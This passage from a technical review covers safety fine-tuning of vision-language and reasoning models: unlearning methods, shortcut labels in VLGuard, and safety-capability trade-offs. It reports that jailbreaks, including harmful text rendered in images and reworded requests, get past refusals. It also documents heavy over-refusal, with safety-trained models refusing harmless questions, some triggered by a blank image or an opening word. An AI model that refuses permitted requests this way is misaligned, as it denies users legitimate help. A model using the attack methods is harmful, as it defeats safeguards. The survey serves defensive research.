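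The miniJailBreakV result is weaker evidence that text training carries over, because most requests in that collection contain readable harmful text. Jailbreak in Pieces is a harder test, and the fall there from 75.7% to 7.5% is large. The comparison with image training is uneven, however, because FigStep is a small set in a single visual format, while PKU-SafeRLHF covers many kinds of harm in many wordings. Plain supervised training on JailBreakV, whose image data is more varied, came within half a point of text unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. Chakraborty and colleagues did not try unlearning with JailBreakV as the training data, which would have been the fairest comparison. They conclude that the range of harms covered matters more than whether the data includes images, and the last row of the table fits that conclusion better than the claim that images are useless.

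These results seem to conflict with Zong and colleagues' finding that text-only safety data barely reduced FigStep attacks on the same model. A later study, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026), narrows the disagreement. It applied Chakraborty and colleagues' loss, with 1,500 harmful text examples, to LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the backbone in different ways. FigStep's success rate fell from 86% to about 1% on LLaVA and was below 5% on the other two models after training.

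The training objective may therefore explain part of the conflict, since Zong and colleagues taught the model to refuse but did not train it to make harmful answers less likely. The ordinary data may also have contributed. Zong and colleagues mixed in 5,000 of LLaVA's own training examples, mostly questions about images with helpful answers, which could have strengthened the habit of complying that Wang and colleagues describe. Balaji and colleagues used only text as ordinary data, so their training never rewarded complying with requests that included an image.

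The success on FigStep did not last when the pictures changed. Balaji and colleagues made 90 new images of harmful text in eleven styles and showed them to the models that had unlearned from text:

| Model | No refusal phrase: text unlearning | No refusal phrase: CrossInf | Unsafe by Llama Guard: text unlearning | Unsafe by Llama Guard: CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2% | 47.1% | 16.3% | 0% |
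| InstructBLIP-7B | 57.7% | 13.5% | 19.2% | 0% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 64.4% | 3.8% | 39.4% | 0% |

FigStep also consists of pictures of text, so training on text must carry over to some such pictures. Whether it does seems to depend on how the text is presented.

Estimates of how much harm came back depend on the evaluator. Three people labelled a sample of answers from before and after unlearning without knowing which model had produced them. About 31% of the answers that string matching counted as successful attacks were safe, often because the model had produced repetitive nonsense. Llama Guard made the opposite error, missing 49% of the unsafe answers overall and 74% of those from models after unlearning. The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between the two evaluators' figures.

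CrossInf, the method in the table's other columns, is Balaji and colleagues' attempt to make unlearning on text carry over to images. It measures how strongly each small block of the backbone links the harmful text to examples in the other modality, then applies the unlearning only to the most influential blocks. The measurement used 50 of these examples, and the model was never trained on them. For LLaVA, the measurement took 75 seconds, or 3.8% of the training time.

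Llama Guard's zeros may be unreliable, given how much it missed. The results also depend heavily on the choice of blocks. The table shows the best setting for each model, picked on the same 90 images. IDEFICS did best when training changed half of its blocks, but failed to refuse 98.1% of the images when training changed only a tenth. A developer using CrossInf would need enough images of harmful requests to choose the setting, and a separate set to check the result.

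Safety training on image data alone can likewise leave a model unsafe on text. After unlearning on image attacks, LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 13.9% of harmful text requests on the same subjects, as judged by Llama Guard, and failed to refuse 40.3% of them. InstructBLIP, which compresses every image into 32 vectors before passing it to the backbone, gave unsafe answers to only 2.8%. How well safety training transfers between text and images depends on the architecture, and Balaji and colleagues say that developers currently cannot predict it without testing.

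Synthetic embeddings are another way to avoid collecting images. *SEA* (2025) optimises vectors that stand in for those the model would normally get from an image, a video or a recording, so the safety examples can be text. It reports strong results for all three kinds of input but describes the work as a preliminary exploration that used only two samples to optimise the embeddings. SafeMLLM offers some independent support, since its training on artificial vectors also protected models from pictures of text. The approach would help most with audio and video, where real safety data is scarcest.

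### When the opening word predicts the label

Labels can also cause harm. Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of VLGuard's requests and found that they were often enough to predict the answer. A single word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions. Another appeared only in harmful requests, and more than half of its uses led to a refusal. A model can therefore do well in training by judging the first word, without considering what the user wants.

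To see whether the models had learned this shortcut, Chen and colleagues reworded VLGuard's harmless questions to begin with a word associated with refusal in the dataset. LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on VLGuard by the mixed method, refused 4.5% of the original questions and 91.8% of the reworded ones. Hiding the opening word from the model made a refusal less likely, which suggests that the word itself caused the refusals. Blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also found that superficial rewording could stop the same model from refusing many harmful requests.

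The shortcut comes from the dataset, so a different dataset produces a different shortcut. After preference training on SPA-VL, another version of LLaVA refused about 39% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, and the rate rose to about 79% when Chen and colleagues changed how the questions began. Preference training compares pairs of answers, but this did not stop the model from learning a superficial cue in the question.

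Over-refusal was severe even when the questions weren't reworded. The original LLaVA refused 14.7% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, and after mixed training on VLGuard it refused 68.7%. These questions look more suspicious than most because SPA-VL's pictures all relate to some kind of harm, but a moderator, nurse or journalist might ask about such pictures every day. XSTest would reveal little of this over-refusal because it has no images.

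### Unlearning without written refusals

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to stop showing the model refusals. They adapted two unlearning methods from text-only models. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

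Here $x$ is a piece of unsafe data, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is its probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The loss falls as the model in training makes unsafe data less probable than the copy does. With $\beta = 0.6$, as in the experiments, the loss is 2.31 when the two probabilities are equal, 0.75 when the model's probability is a tenth of the copy's, and 0.20 when it is a hundredth. The loss therefore pushes the model less as unsafe data becomes less probable. The reversed loss in Chakraborty and colleagues' method can keep pushing until the model breaks, which is one reason that method needs a term to preserve ordinary answers.

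Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal signals:

$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[\left\| M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{v} \right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the output of a middle layer for the unsafe input, $\mathbf{v}$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets its length. Training pushes the output for unsafe inputs towards this random vector, so that later layers receive no useful information. Chen and colleagues applied this method to layers 4, 5 and 6.

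Neither loss is safe to use alone. Both versions add ordinary supervised training on harmless examples and a second term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on them. Chen and colleagues found that applying the unlearning objectives directly, as researchers do with text-only models, often made training unstable or made the vision-language model collapse. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

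| Share of requests | Original | VLGuard, mixed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, VLGuard: answered | 64.3% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmful, VLGuard, reworded: answered | 90.3% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Harmful, SPA-VL: answered | 46.4% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 17.7% |
| Harmless, VLGuard: refused | 0.4% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmless, VLGuard, reworded: refused | 0.4% | 91.8% | 11.7% | 7.6% |
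| Harmless, SPA-VL: refused | 14.7% | 68.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |

Supervised training did slightly better on harmful requests in their original wording, but unlearning was far less sensitive to rewording and refused far fewer harmless questions. Even with a tenth of the safety data, the unlearning methods NPO and RMU let through only 5.2% and 7.5% of VLGuard's harmful requests.

RMU's responses to harmful requests were 94.0% irrelevant and 4.8% refusals, while NPO's were 46.4% irrelevant and 51.1% refusals. The judge's instructions define "irrelevant" to include vague, poorly written and nonsensical text, so RMU may be safe in large part because its answers are useless.

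Irrelevant answers also make the over-refusal figures harder to interpret. Those figures count only refusals, so a nonsensical answer to a harmless question counts the same as a useful one. Widespread nonsense is unlikely, because accuracy on four tests of ordinary visual questions fell by less than two points after NPO or RMU. But those tests don't include the suspicious-looking questions on which over-refusal is worst. Settling this would require judging the quality of the answers to SPA-VL's harmless questions.

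Unlearning removes only the need for written refusals, although Chen and colleagues call it label-free. Both methods still need VLGuard's division into safe and unsafe examples. RMU also needs harmful answers, which Chen and colleagues collected from the original LLaVA and sorted by harmfulness using Llama-2-13B-Chat. A developer who adopts RMU no longer needs the refusals, which are the easiest part of the data to produce, but has to store a collection of harmful text.

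Balancing the dataset might fix the same fault more simply. If harmful and harmless requests began with the same words in the same proportions, the first word wouldn't predict whether a request was harmful. Pham and colleagues spent $0.70 on rewriting 3,000 answers, which suggests that a language model could reword the requests cheaply. Chen and colleagues compared unlearning with training on VLGuard in its original wording and with a version of LLaVA trained on filtered data, but they didn't test a rebalanced VLGuard. Their experiments therefore show that VLGuard's labels taught a bad shortcut, but not that labels necessarily do.

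### Threatening pictures and neutral questions

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* goes further and uses neither harmful requests nor safety labels. For its method, VSFA, GPT-4o-mini turned the abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, with warning signs, surveillance screens and dark laboratories. An image generator then produced 700 pictures from the descriptions. For each picture, GPT-4o-mini answered six plain questions, such as what the scene shows or what the place might be for. The 4,200 question-answer pairs contain no refusals and avoid words such as "danger" and "risk".

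The idea is that a model takes on the attitude implied by its training material. Other researchers had found that training a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. VSFA's developers hoped for the reverse, in which repeated exposure to threatening scenes would make a model watchful. The table gives averages over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL, and the share of harmless MM-Vet questions each model refused:

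| Model | Attack success: original | VLGuard | VSFA | Harmless refused: VLGuard | VSFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7% | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.7% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.1% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 10.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 9.0% | 2.6% |

VSFA was worse than VLGuard on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench for every model but better on SPA-VL, so their averages were nearly equal. VSFA's low refusal rate on harmless questions makes sense, because its training data contained nothing to refuse. The fall in attack success is large enough to take seriously but much harder to explain.

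The comparison with VLGuard probably makes VSFA look better than it is. In these tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 20.5% of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests and 8.8% of FigStep's after VLGuard training. Wang and colleagues measured 0.18% and 0% for the same model and training dataset, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.6% and 0%. GPT-4o judged the answers in the VSFA tests, while Wang and colleagues used string matching, but the more obvious explanation is that this VLGuard model was less safe than usual. VSFA would do much worse than VLGuard on both test sets if it were compared with the VLGuard results in the other papers.

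The explanation is also unproven. An internal feature of the model became more active after training. Artificially strengthening it in the original model made attacks less successful, and removing it from the trained model made them more successful. This shows that the feature affects refusals, but not that the threatening pictures explain the increase in its activity. GPT-4o-mini is itself safety-trained, and the model may have learned caution from its 4,200 answers, whatever the pictures contained. Training on answers to the same questions about cheerful pictures would help to distinguish between these explanations.

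The recipe also had a weaker safety effect when its developers replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro, which they attribute to longer and more abstract picture descriptions. In their ablation, images alone worked better than text-only safety data or a mixture of text and images, with the mixture 4 to 7 points behind images alone. This is more evidence against relying on text, but the method is so unlike the others that we can infer little from it about refusals learned from harmful requests.

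### What a developer still has to buy

For a model whose backbone already refuses harmful text, the parts of a dataset like VLGuard that take the most work to produce look mostly optional. Refusals can be one stock sentence, if the developer accepts blunter answers. The training images can usually be unrelated to the requests. The requests should still be harmful, because harmful requests restore refusals of plain text and work even when they make up a tiny share of the training data. But they can come from public text collections, which are already labelled. The remaining work is mostly assembling the parts. None of the studies in this group trained a model on public harmful text, random pictures and a stock refusal together, so a developer would have to test the combination.

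Money saved on explanations would be better spent on harmless examples. Wang and colleagues' models refused half of the harmless questions when trained without ordinary data, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that adding more harmless requests isn't enough if they are worded differently from the harmful ones. The most useful harmless examples would have the same opening words, subjects and kinds of picture as the harmful set. These need more checking than ordinary data, because an error teaches the model to answer a dangerous request.

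Testing still requires some images of harmful requests, and training probably does too. Text unlearning seemed complete until Balaji and colleagues tested it with new styles of picture, and they found the weakness with only 90 images. People can check the answers to so few images by hand, which matters because Llama Guard missed most of the unsafe answers that remained after unlearning.

The savings apply mainly to requests whose harm is visible in the words, whether those words are in the prompt or in the image. FigStep and much of MM-SafetyBench are of this kind. When a harmless question becomes dangerous only because of the picture beside it, neither text alone nor text paired with a random image contains the danger. For those cases the developer still needs matched pairs of images and questions, labelled by someone who considered both.

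## Does safety training have to lower general performance?

Two research groups that trained models on VLGuard reached opposite answers. Zong and colleagues found almost no loss on ordinary visual questions. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, reports that after training on the same dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 62.90% to 45.79% on questions that involve several images, while InternVL2.5-8B fell only from 60.70% to 58.68%.

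A lower benchmark score after safety training can have three causes. The model may get questions wrong that it used to get right. It may refuse harmless questions, which benchmarks usually mark as wrong. Or, if it writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning may get worse or disappear. Much of the disagreement about whether safety training lowers performance arises because a single accuracy figure does not separate these causes.

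### One dataset, three models

Ding and colleagues chose benchmarks that differ in the number of images per question. MMStar has one, MMMU has one or several, and their subset of MMT-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test, always has several. They compared VLGuard as published, VLGuard with rewritten answers, and a text-only set of 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The last column gives the share of safe MSSBench requests the model handled correctly.

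| Model | Safety data | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 34.1% | 36.4% | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| | Text only | 32.2% | 36.1% | 46.4% | 98.3% |
| | VLGuard, post-hoc | 31.1% | 33.0% | 45.0% | 95.3% |
| | VLGuard, mixed | 31.7% | 33.2% | 37.4% | 97.7% |
| | VLGuard, rewritten | 32.5% | 35.7% | 47.5% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 58.5% | 51.0% | 62.9% | 99.2% |
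| | Text only | 56.9% | 49.7% | 62.8% | 99.6% |
| | VLGuard, post-hoc | 51.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 64.4% |
| | VLGuard, rewritten | 57.5% | 44.7% | 61.8% | 91.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 62.9% | 54.3% | 60.7% | 99.7% |
| | Text only | 60.5% | 54.0% | 59.1% | 99.3% |
| | VLGuard, post-hoc | 61.7% | 52.7% | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| | VLGuard, rewritten | 62.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% | 88.3% |

After training on VLGuard as published, every model's score fell most on the multi-image test. Training on text-only data lowered the two newer models' scores less but also protected them less. FigStep attacks still succeeded 18.8% of the time on Qwen2-VL and 30.6% on InternVL2.5, compared with zero after training on VLGuard.

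### Refusals that count as wrong answers

Ding and colleagues read the failed answers and found that most began with "I'm sorry". If the refusals were spread evenly over the questions, refusing about 27% of them would explain Qwen2-VL's entire 17-point drop, even if the model had forgotten nothing.

The VLGuard-trained models were then tested on safe MSSBench instructions in three forms. Qwen2-VL refused 33% of the instructions with the matching photograph, 42% with a blank white image, and 18% as text alone. A blank image contains nothing dangerous, so the model had apparently learned to treat the presence of an image as a reason to refuse. InternVL2.5 refused 43%, 49% and 38%, in the same order, so its over-refusal depended much less on having an image.

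InternVL2.5 refused at least as many safe instructions as Qwen2-VL in every form, although its benchmark scores barely moved. The gap is even wider on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image requests that oversensitive models tend to refuse. InternVL2.5 refused 5.7% of them before safety training, 26.7% after training on text and 87.3% after VLGuard. Text training and VLGuard lowered average accuracy on the three benchmarks in the table by similar amounts, 1.4 and 1.6 points, so accuracy alone would not show how many more harmless requests the model refused after VLGuard.

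The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.7 on MM-Vet after training on VLGuard and 51.0 after training on threatening pictures, although the VLGuard version refused more than three times as many questions. If refusals scored zero, the VLGuard version averaged about 57 on the questions it answered, compared with 52 for the other.

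To measure how much safety training increases over-refusal, researchers need to know how often the model refused safe requests with images before that training. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested released models without adding safety training. Most refused under 5% of safe requests in plain text, but 10% to 60% when the same kind of text appeared as an image.

### Answers that reason before they decline

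Ding and colleagues suspected that VLGuard's short, similar refusals caused the losses. They had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, rewrite the answers to the 2,000 unsafe examples to explain why the input was unsafe before giving a safe response. When trained on the new answers, Qwen2-VL recovered nearly all of its multi-image loss, and FigStep attacks still succeeded only 0.2% of the time. However, its MMMU score remained more than six points below the original model's. That gap looks more like lost ability than unnecessary refusals, since the model now handled 91% of safe requests correctly.

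Training on the rewritten answers did not teach the models to recognise danger that depends on context. The VLGuard-trained models got about 60% correct on the unsafe half of MSSBench, mostly because they refused nearly everything that looked similar. With the rewritten answers, the rate fell to 23% for Qwen2-VL and 35% for InternVL2.5.

They built MIS (Multi-Image Safety) to try to teach this kind of judgment. Each example has two images and a question that links them. For instance, a picture of a camera and one of a bedroom can together suggest secret filming. Language models wrote the questions from harmful elements in existing datasets, an image generator made the pictures, and human experts and GPT-4o filtered the results. InternVL2.5-78B then wrote answers that identify what each image shows, work out the risk and give a safe response. The training set has about 4,000 of these examples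 plus 500 ordinary ones. The developers call training on it MIRage.

MIRage cut the success rate of attacks on InternVL2.5-8B from 80.1% to 0.2% on the easier part of the MIS test set, and raised the model's average accuracy on five general benchmarks from 60.47% to 61.30%. The MIS result overstates the safety gain because the same pipeline produced the training and test examples. SIUO, a separate set of 167 cases in which harmless text and a harmless image are dangerous together, is better evidence. The model's share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 24.9% to 71.3%.

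The gain of 0.83 points in general accuracy owes little to the safety examples:

| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | MuirBench (several images) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.35% | 60.47% |
| MIS without ordinary examples | 51.54% | 60.53% |
| MIS with 500 ordinary examples | 54.15% | 61.30% |
| Rewritten VLGuard | 45.88% | 58.49% |
| Rewritten VLGuard with the same 500 | 51.53% | 60.12% |
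| Rewritten VLGuard with 6,000 others | 47.58% | 59.71% |

Training on MIS without the 500 ordinary examples left accuracy unchanged. That is still a good result for about 4,000 safety examples, and three other models also gained slightly on average with the full mixture. The last two rows are more useful to a developer because they show that the 500 examples, which came from a dataset built for models that handle several images, restored more of the lost performance than 6,000 drawn from other sources. The content of the ordinary examples seems to matter more than their number.

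An ablation supports the explanation based on refusal wording. When the researchers rewrote the MIS answers to begin with "I'm sorry", average accuracy fell to 59.86%, and the share of safe MSSBench requests handled correctly fell from 87.7% to 43.7%.

Ding and colleagues describe MIRage as having no trade-off, which is true of accuracy. But after MIRage, InternVL2.5 refused 20.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 5.7%. Its score on safe MSSBench requests also fell by 12 points, which they attribute to a judge that penalises useful answers for including a warning. In one example, the model gave tennis advice for a child and mentioned protective gear. That explanation is reasonable, but they offer no similar one for the increase in MOSSBench refusals.

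### Why the first tests found so little loss

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, so it allows the closest comparison. Zong and colleagues found that its average on ScienceQA and VizWiz fell by less than half a point after post-hoc training. In the later tests, the post-hoc version lost about three points each on MMStar and MMMU and 5.5 on MMT-Bench, while the mixed version lost 13 on MMT-Bench. The mixed version's training included all of LLaVA's ordinary instruction data, so a shortage of ordinary examples cannot explain its loss. Each VLGuard example contains a single image, and neither ScienceQA nor VizWiz would reveal damage to a model's ability to handle several images.

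The base model matters too, because newer models have more ability to lose. Qwen2-VL, for example, started almost 15 points ahead of LLaVA on MMMU. The training data also differed. Zong and colleagues mixed in 5,000 of LLaVA's original examples, whereas the post-hoc training set for InternVL2.5 had only the 1,000 or so harmless examples from VLGuard.

The difference between Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 is harder to interpret because Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5 on VLGuard themselves but downloaded a version of Qwen2-VL that another group had trained. The settings may have differed, and a high learning rate alone can damage a model. The 17-point loss in that one trained model is therefore weak evidence that Qwen2-VL is inherently more fragile. It may also exaggerate the benefit of rewriting the answers, because the researchers trained Qwen2-VL on the rewritten answers themselves. On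 InternVL2.5, where they ran both versions, rewriting recovered one point on MMT-Bench.

### What the trade-off theory proves

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the conflict mathematically for text models. The analysis covers a developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a new task, such as coding. The original safety data may be private, so the developer uses a substitute.

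One strategy adds the loss on the substitute data, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the loss on the task. This has the same form as the supervised objective for safety fine-tuning, so the result is relevant in both directions, although the experiments cover only the addition of new abilities. The analysis assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model is flexible enough to learn the right answers for each dataset. It defines the capability gap $G_f$ as the amount by which the model's task loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. For any exact solution of the training problem,

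$$G_f \leq \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\, \text{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is the frequency of request $x$ in the safety data, and $\hat{\mu}(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the answers to $x$ in the safety data and the task data. The sum covers only requests that occur in both datasets, and a request adds nothing if its answer is the same in both. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety requests also occur in the task data, and the divergence between the two answers to each shared request is 2. The capability gap is then at most $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$. If only a hundredth of the safety requests occur in the task data, the limit falls to 0.01.

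Less overlap between safety data and task data therefore allows a better trade-off. The upper bound on the loss of safety is smaller when the substitute data resembles the original safety data in both requests and answers, and when $\lambda$ is larger.

Despite the paper's title, the formula sets only a maximum for the loss of capability, not a minimum. With no overlap, that maximum is zero, however heavily the developer weights safety. The theorem also doesn't explain Qwen2-VL's result. VLGuard contains no multi-image questions, so by the strict definition it has no overlap with MMT-Bench, and post-hoc training included nothing to protect the model's ability to answer such questions. Performance fell because the model applied what it learned about some requests to others, which the theorem doesn't account for. The theorem's condition about conflicting answers is still useful advice. Harmless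 examples that resemble the harmful ones add no conflict as long as their answers are the ones an ordinary user would want.

The second strategy needs no safety data. It trains on the task alone and keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safety-trained model:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_s\| \leq \epsilon$$

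If the safety loss changes at a rate of at most $L_s$ within that region, it can rise by at most $L_s\epsilon$. The guaranteed improvement on the task is larger when the task loss is steeper at the starting point $\theta_s$. In the experiments, this strategy kept the safety gap small, but the model learned less of the new task.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, using a general instruction dataset called Orca in place of safety data. Fine-tuning on code, which has little in common with Orca, left the smallest capability gap. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose instructions are similar to Orca's, left a larger one. These tests measure how well a model keeps earlier training of any kind, rather than whether it still refuses requests.

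*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning must weaken safety under certain geometric conditions, and derives a fourth-power law for how this loss of safety grows. Even if correct, this would not show that safety training must lower ability, because it concerns safety lost to later training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but does not justify assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

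### Putting safety in a separate subspace

If safety training lowers general performance by overwriting what the model already uses, a developer could try to confine the changes to directions the model uses little. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA does this almost by itself. All their experiments use text-only models.

The researchers first fully fine-tuned the models on jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, mixed with ordinary data from one of three sources. Mixing in LIMA produced the largest safety gain but also the largest loss of ability. OpenOrca caused the smallest loss of ability, with a smaller safety gain than LIMA. The researchers then kept 4,000 safety examples fixed and raised the number of OpenOrca examples from 4,000 to 20,000. More ordinary data preserved more ability but weakened the safety gain, and no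 setting improved safety without some loss of ability.

LoRA on the 4,000 safety examples alone did better. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and MATH-500 tests mathematics:

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
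| | Full, with ordinary data | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | Full, with ordinary data | 15.30% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

Llama's 9.3% on MMLU is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so forgetting alone cannot explain it. Mou and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often refused harmless questions.

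The proposed explanation uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into the input directions it responds to and the strength of each response. Let $V_0$ hold the main input directions of the original matrix and $V_\Delta$ those of the change made by safety training. The two interfere little if

$$V_\Delta^T V_0 \approx 0$$

Suppose an ordinary input points along $(1, 0)$. A safety update that responds only to $(0, 1)$ leaves the output for that input unchanged, while one that responds to $(0.6, 0.8)$ affects it at 60% of full strength. In the trained models, the largest similarity between the directions of ordinary inputs and those the safety update responds to was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also changed the weights of most layers more than full fine-tuning did, but it shifted the internal signals for harmless requests less.

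The low figure for LoRA is less remarkable than it sounds. Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that size have a typical similarity of about 0.016. The largest of the 64 comparisons in each matrix would usually be around 0.04 by chance. The comparison also covers only the eight strongest directions of the original matrix, and the model's abilities surely depend on many more. Better evidence for the theory is that LoRA training on finance or code overlapped more with the original directions, and harmed general performance more, than LoRA training on safety did.

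LoRA did not preserve general performance on every model. Mistral-7B's MMLU score fell from 56.8% to 53.4%. LoRA also gave weaker protection with preference training. After DPO on Qwen2.5, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw similar losses when they used LoRA with SPA-VL. The effect on vision-language models is less certain, because safety training can also interfere with general performance through the projector and the image signals.

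*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes to enforce the separation directly. The method uses small reference datasets for abilities such as reasoning and coding, and computes the direction in which training on each would change the weights. To protect these abilities, it removes the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. If the update is $(3, 4)$ and the protected direction is $(1, 0)$, the model receives only $(0, 4)$. The method again needs ordinary data, though only a small amount, and it does not protect abilities that no reference set represents.

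### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them on worked examples or with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. This training can weaken a model's safety, and safety training can damage its reasoning.

*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 multimodal reasoning models and compared seven of them with their base models. Across three jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded 11.5 percentage points more often on average after reasoning training, but the increases varied widely. Three models built on the same base, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, had average increases of 9, 15 and 30 points. The attack success rate barely changed for MM-Eureka, which was trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The effect on safety evidently depends a great deal on how a developer teaches reasoning.

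*SafeMLRM* (2025) calls the loss of safety a "reasoning tax". It reports attack rates 3.4 times as high as in the base models on average, and 25 times as high for some kinds of request, such as those about illegal activity. When the base rate is low, even a small absolute increase can produce a large ratio. It also found that 16.9% of unsafe reasoning steps still led to a safe answer.

Reasoning can also help a model detect danger. Kimi-VL's share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 25.0% to 35.9% in its reasoning version, because the model spent longer on the details of the image and the question. Larger comparisons disagree on whether reasoning improves safety. *MME-Safety* (2026) found that switching on step-by-step reasoning made harmful answers more frequent and more severe. *DeepSight* (2026) reports a slightly higher average safety rate for multimodal reasoning models than for other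 models, 0.563 against 0.538, but the two groups contain different models, so the difference may not be due to reasoning. Comparisons between a model and its own base are more convincing, and most of them show that reasoning makes models less safe against jailbreaks.

In the other direction, the clearest multimodal measurement is again from Ding and colleagues. They fine-tuned MiMo-VL-7B-RL, an open reasoning model, after having another model write a chain of reasoning for each safety example:

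| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench | FigStep attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 11.0% |
| Text-only safety data | 68.1% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 8.6% |
| VLGuard | 49.1% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 5.4% |
| VLGuard, rewritten | 66.5% | 57.7% | 58.3% | 4.8% |

Training on VLGuard lowered this model's score by about 20 points on each benchmark, including the single-image one, and made the model modestly safer. Rewritten answers reduced the loss to between three and four points. The researchers attribute the loss to over-refusal, but the scores don't show whether the model refused to answer or reasoned incorrectly.

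Safety training does make models refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests before safety training and 95.0% after training on VLGuard. After training on the dataset from *Think in Safety*, it refused 64.0%. That dataset has about 4,400 examples with safety reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so including reasoning does not by itself prevent over-refusal.

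Keeping the reasoning in safety training examples helps. When Lou and colleagues removed it and trained on the answers alone, the models often refused without any reasoning. With the reasoning included, the FigStep attack's success rate on R1-Onevision fell from 72.2% to 15.8%, compared with 20.8% for answers alone and 36.6% for VLGuard. These results don't show whether the models still solved ordinary problems as well as before.

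Text-only studies have measured that loss more directly. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on reasoning as how much a model's reasoning performance falls after safety training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.2 points for one model and 14.6 for another. Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset with long chains of reasoning, lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety.

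*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of reasoning accuracy to the unfamiliar style of the safety data, which usually comes from another model or from people. Its method rewrites the examples to resemble the target model's own output. The paper reports average reasoning accuracy 30.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same direct refusals, with safety maintained. The loss also grew as the data became less like the model's own writing. This may partly explain why training on VLGuard did so much damage to MiMo-VL, since the training examples joined one model's reasoning to another model's short refusals.

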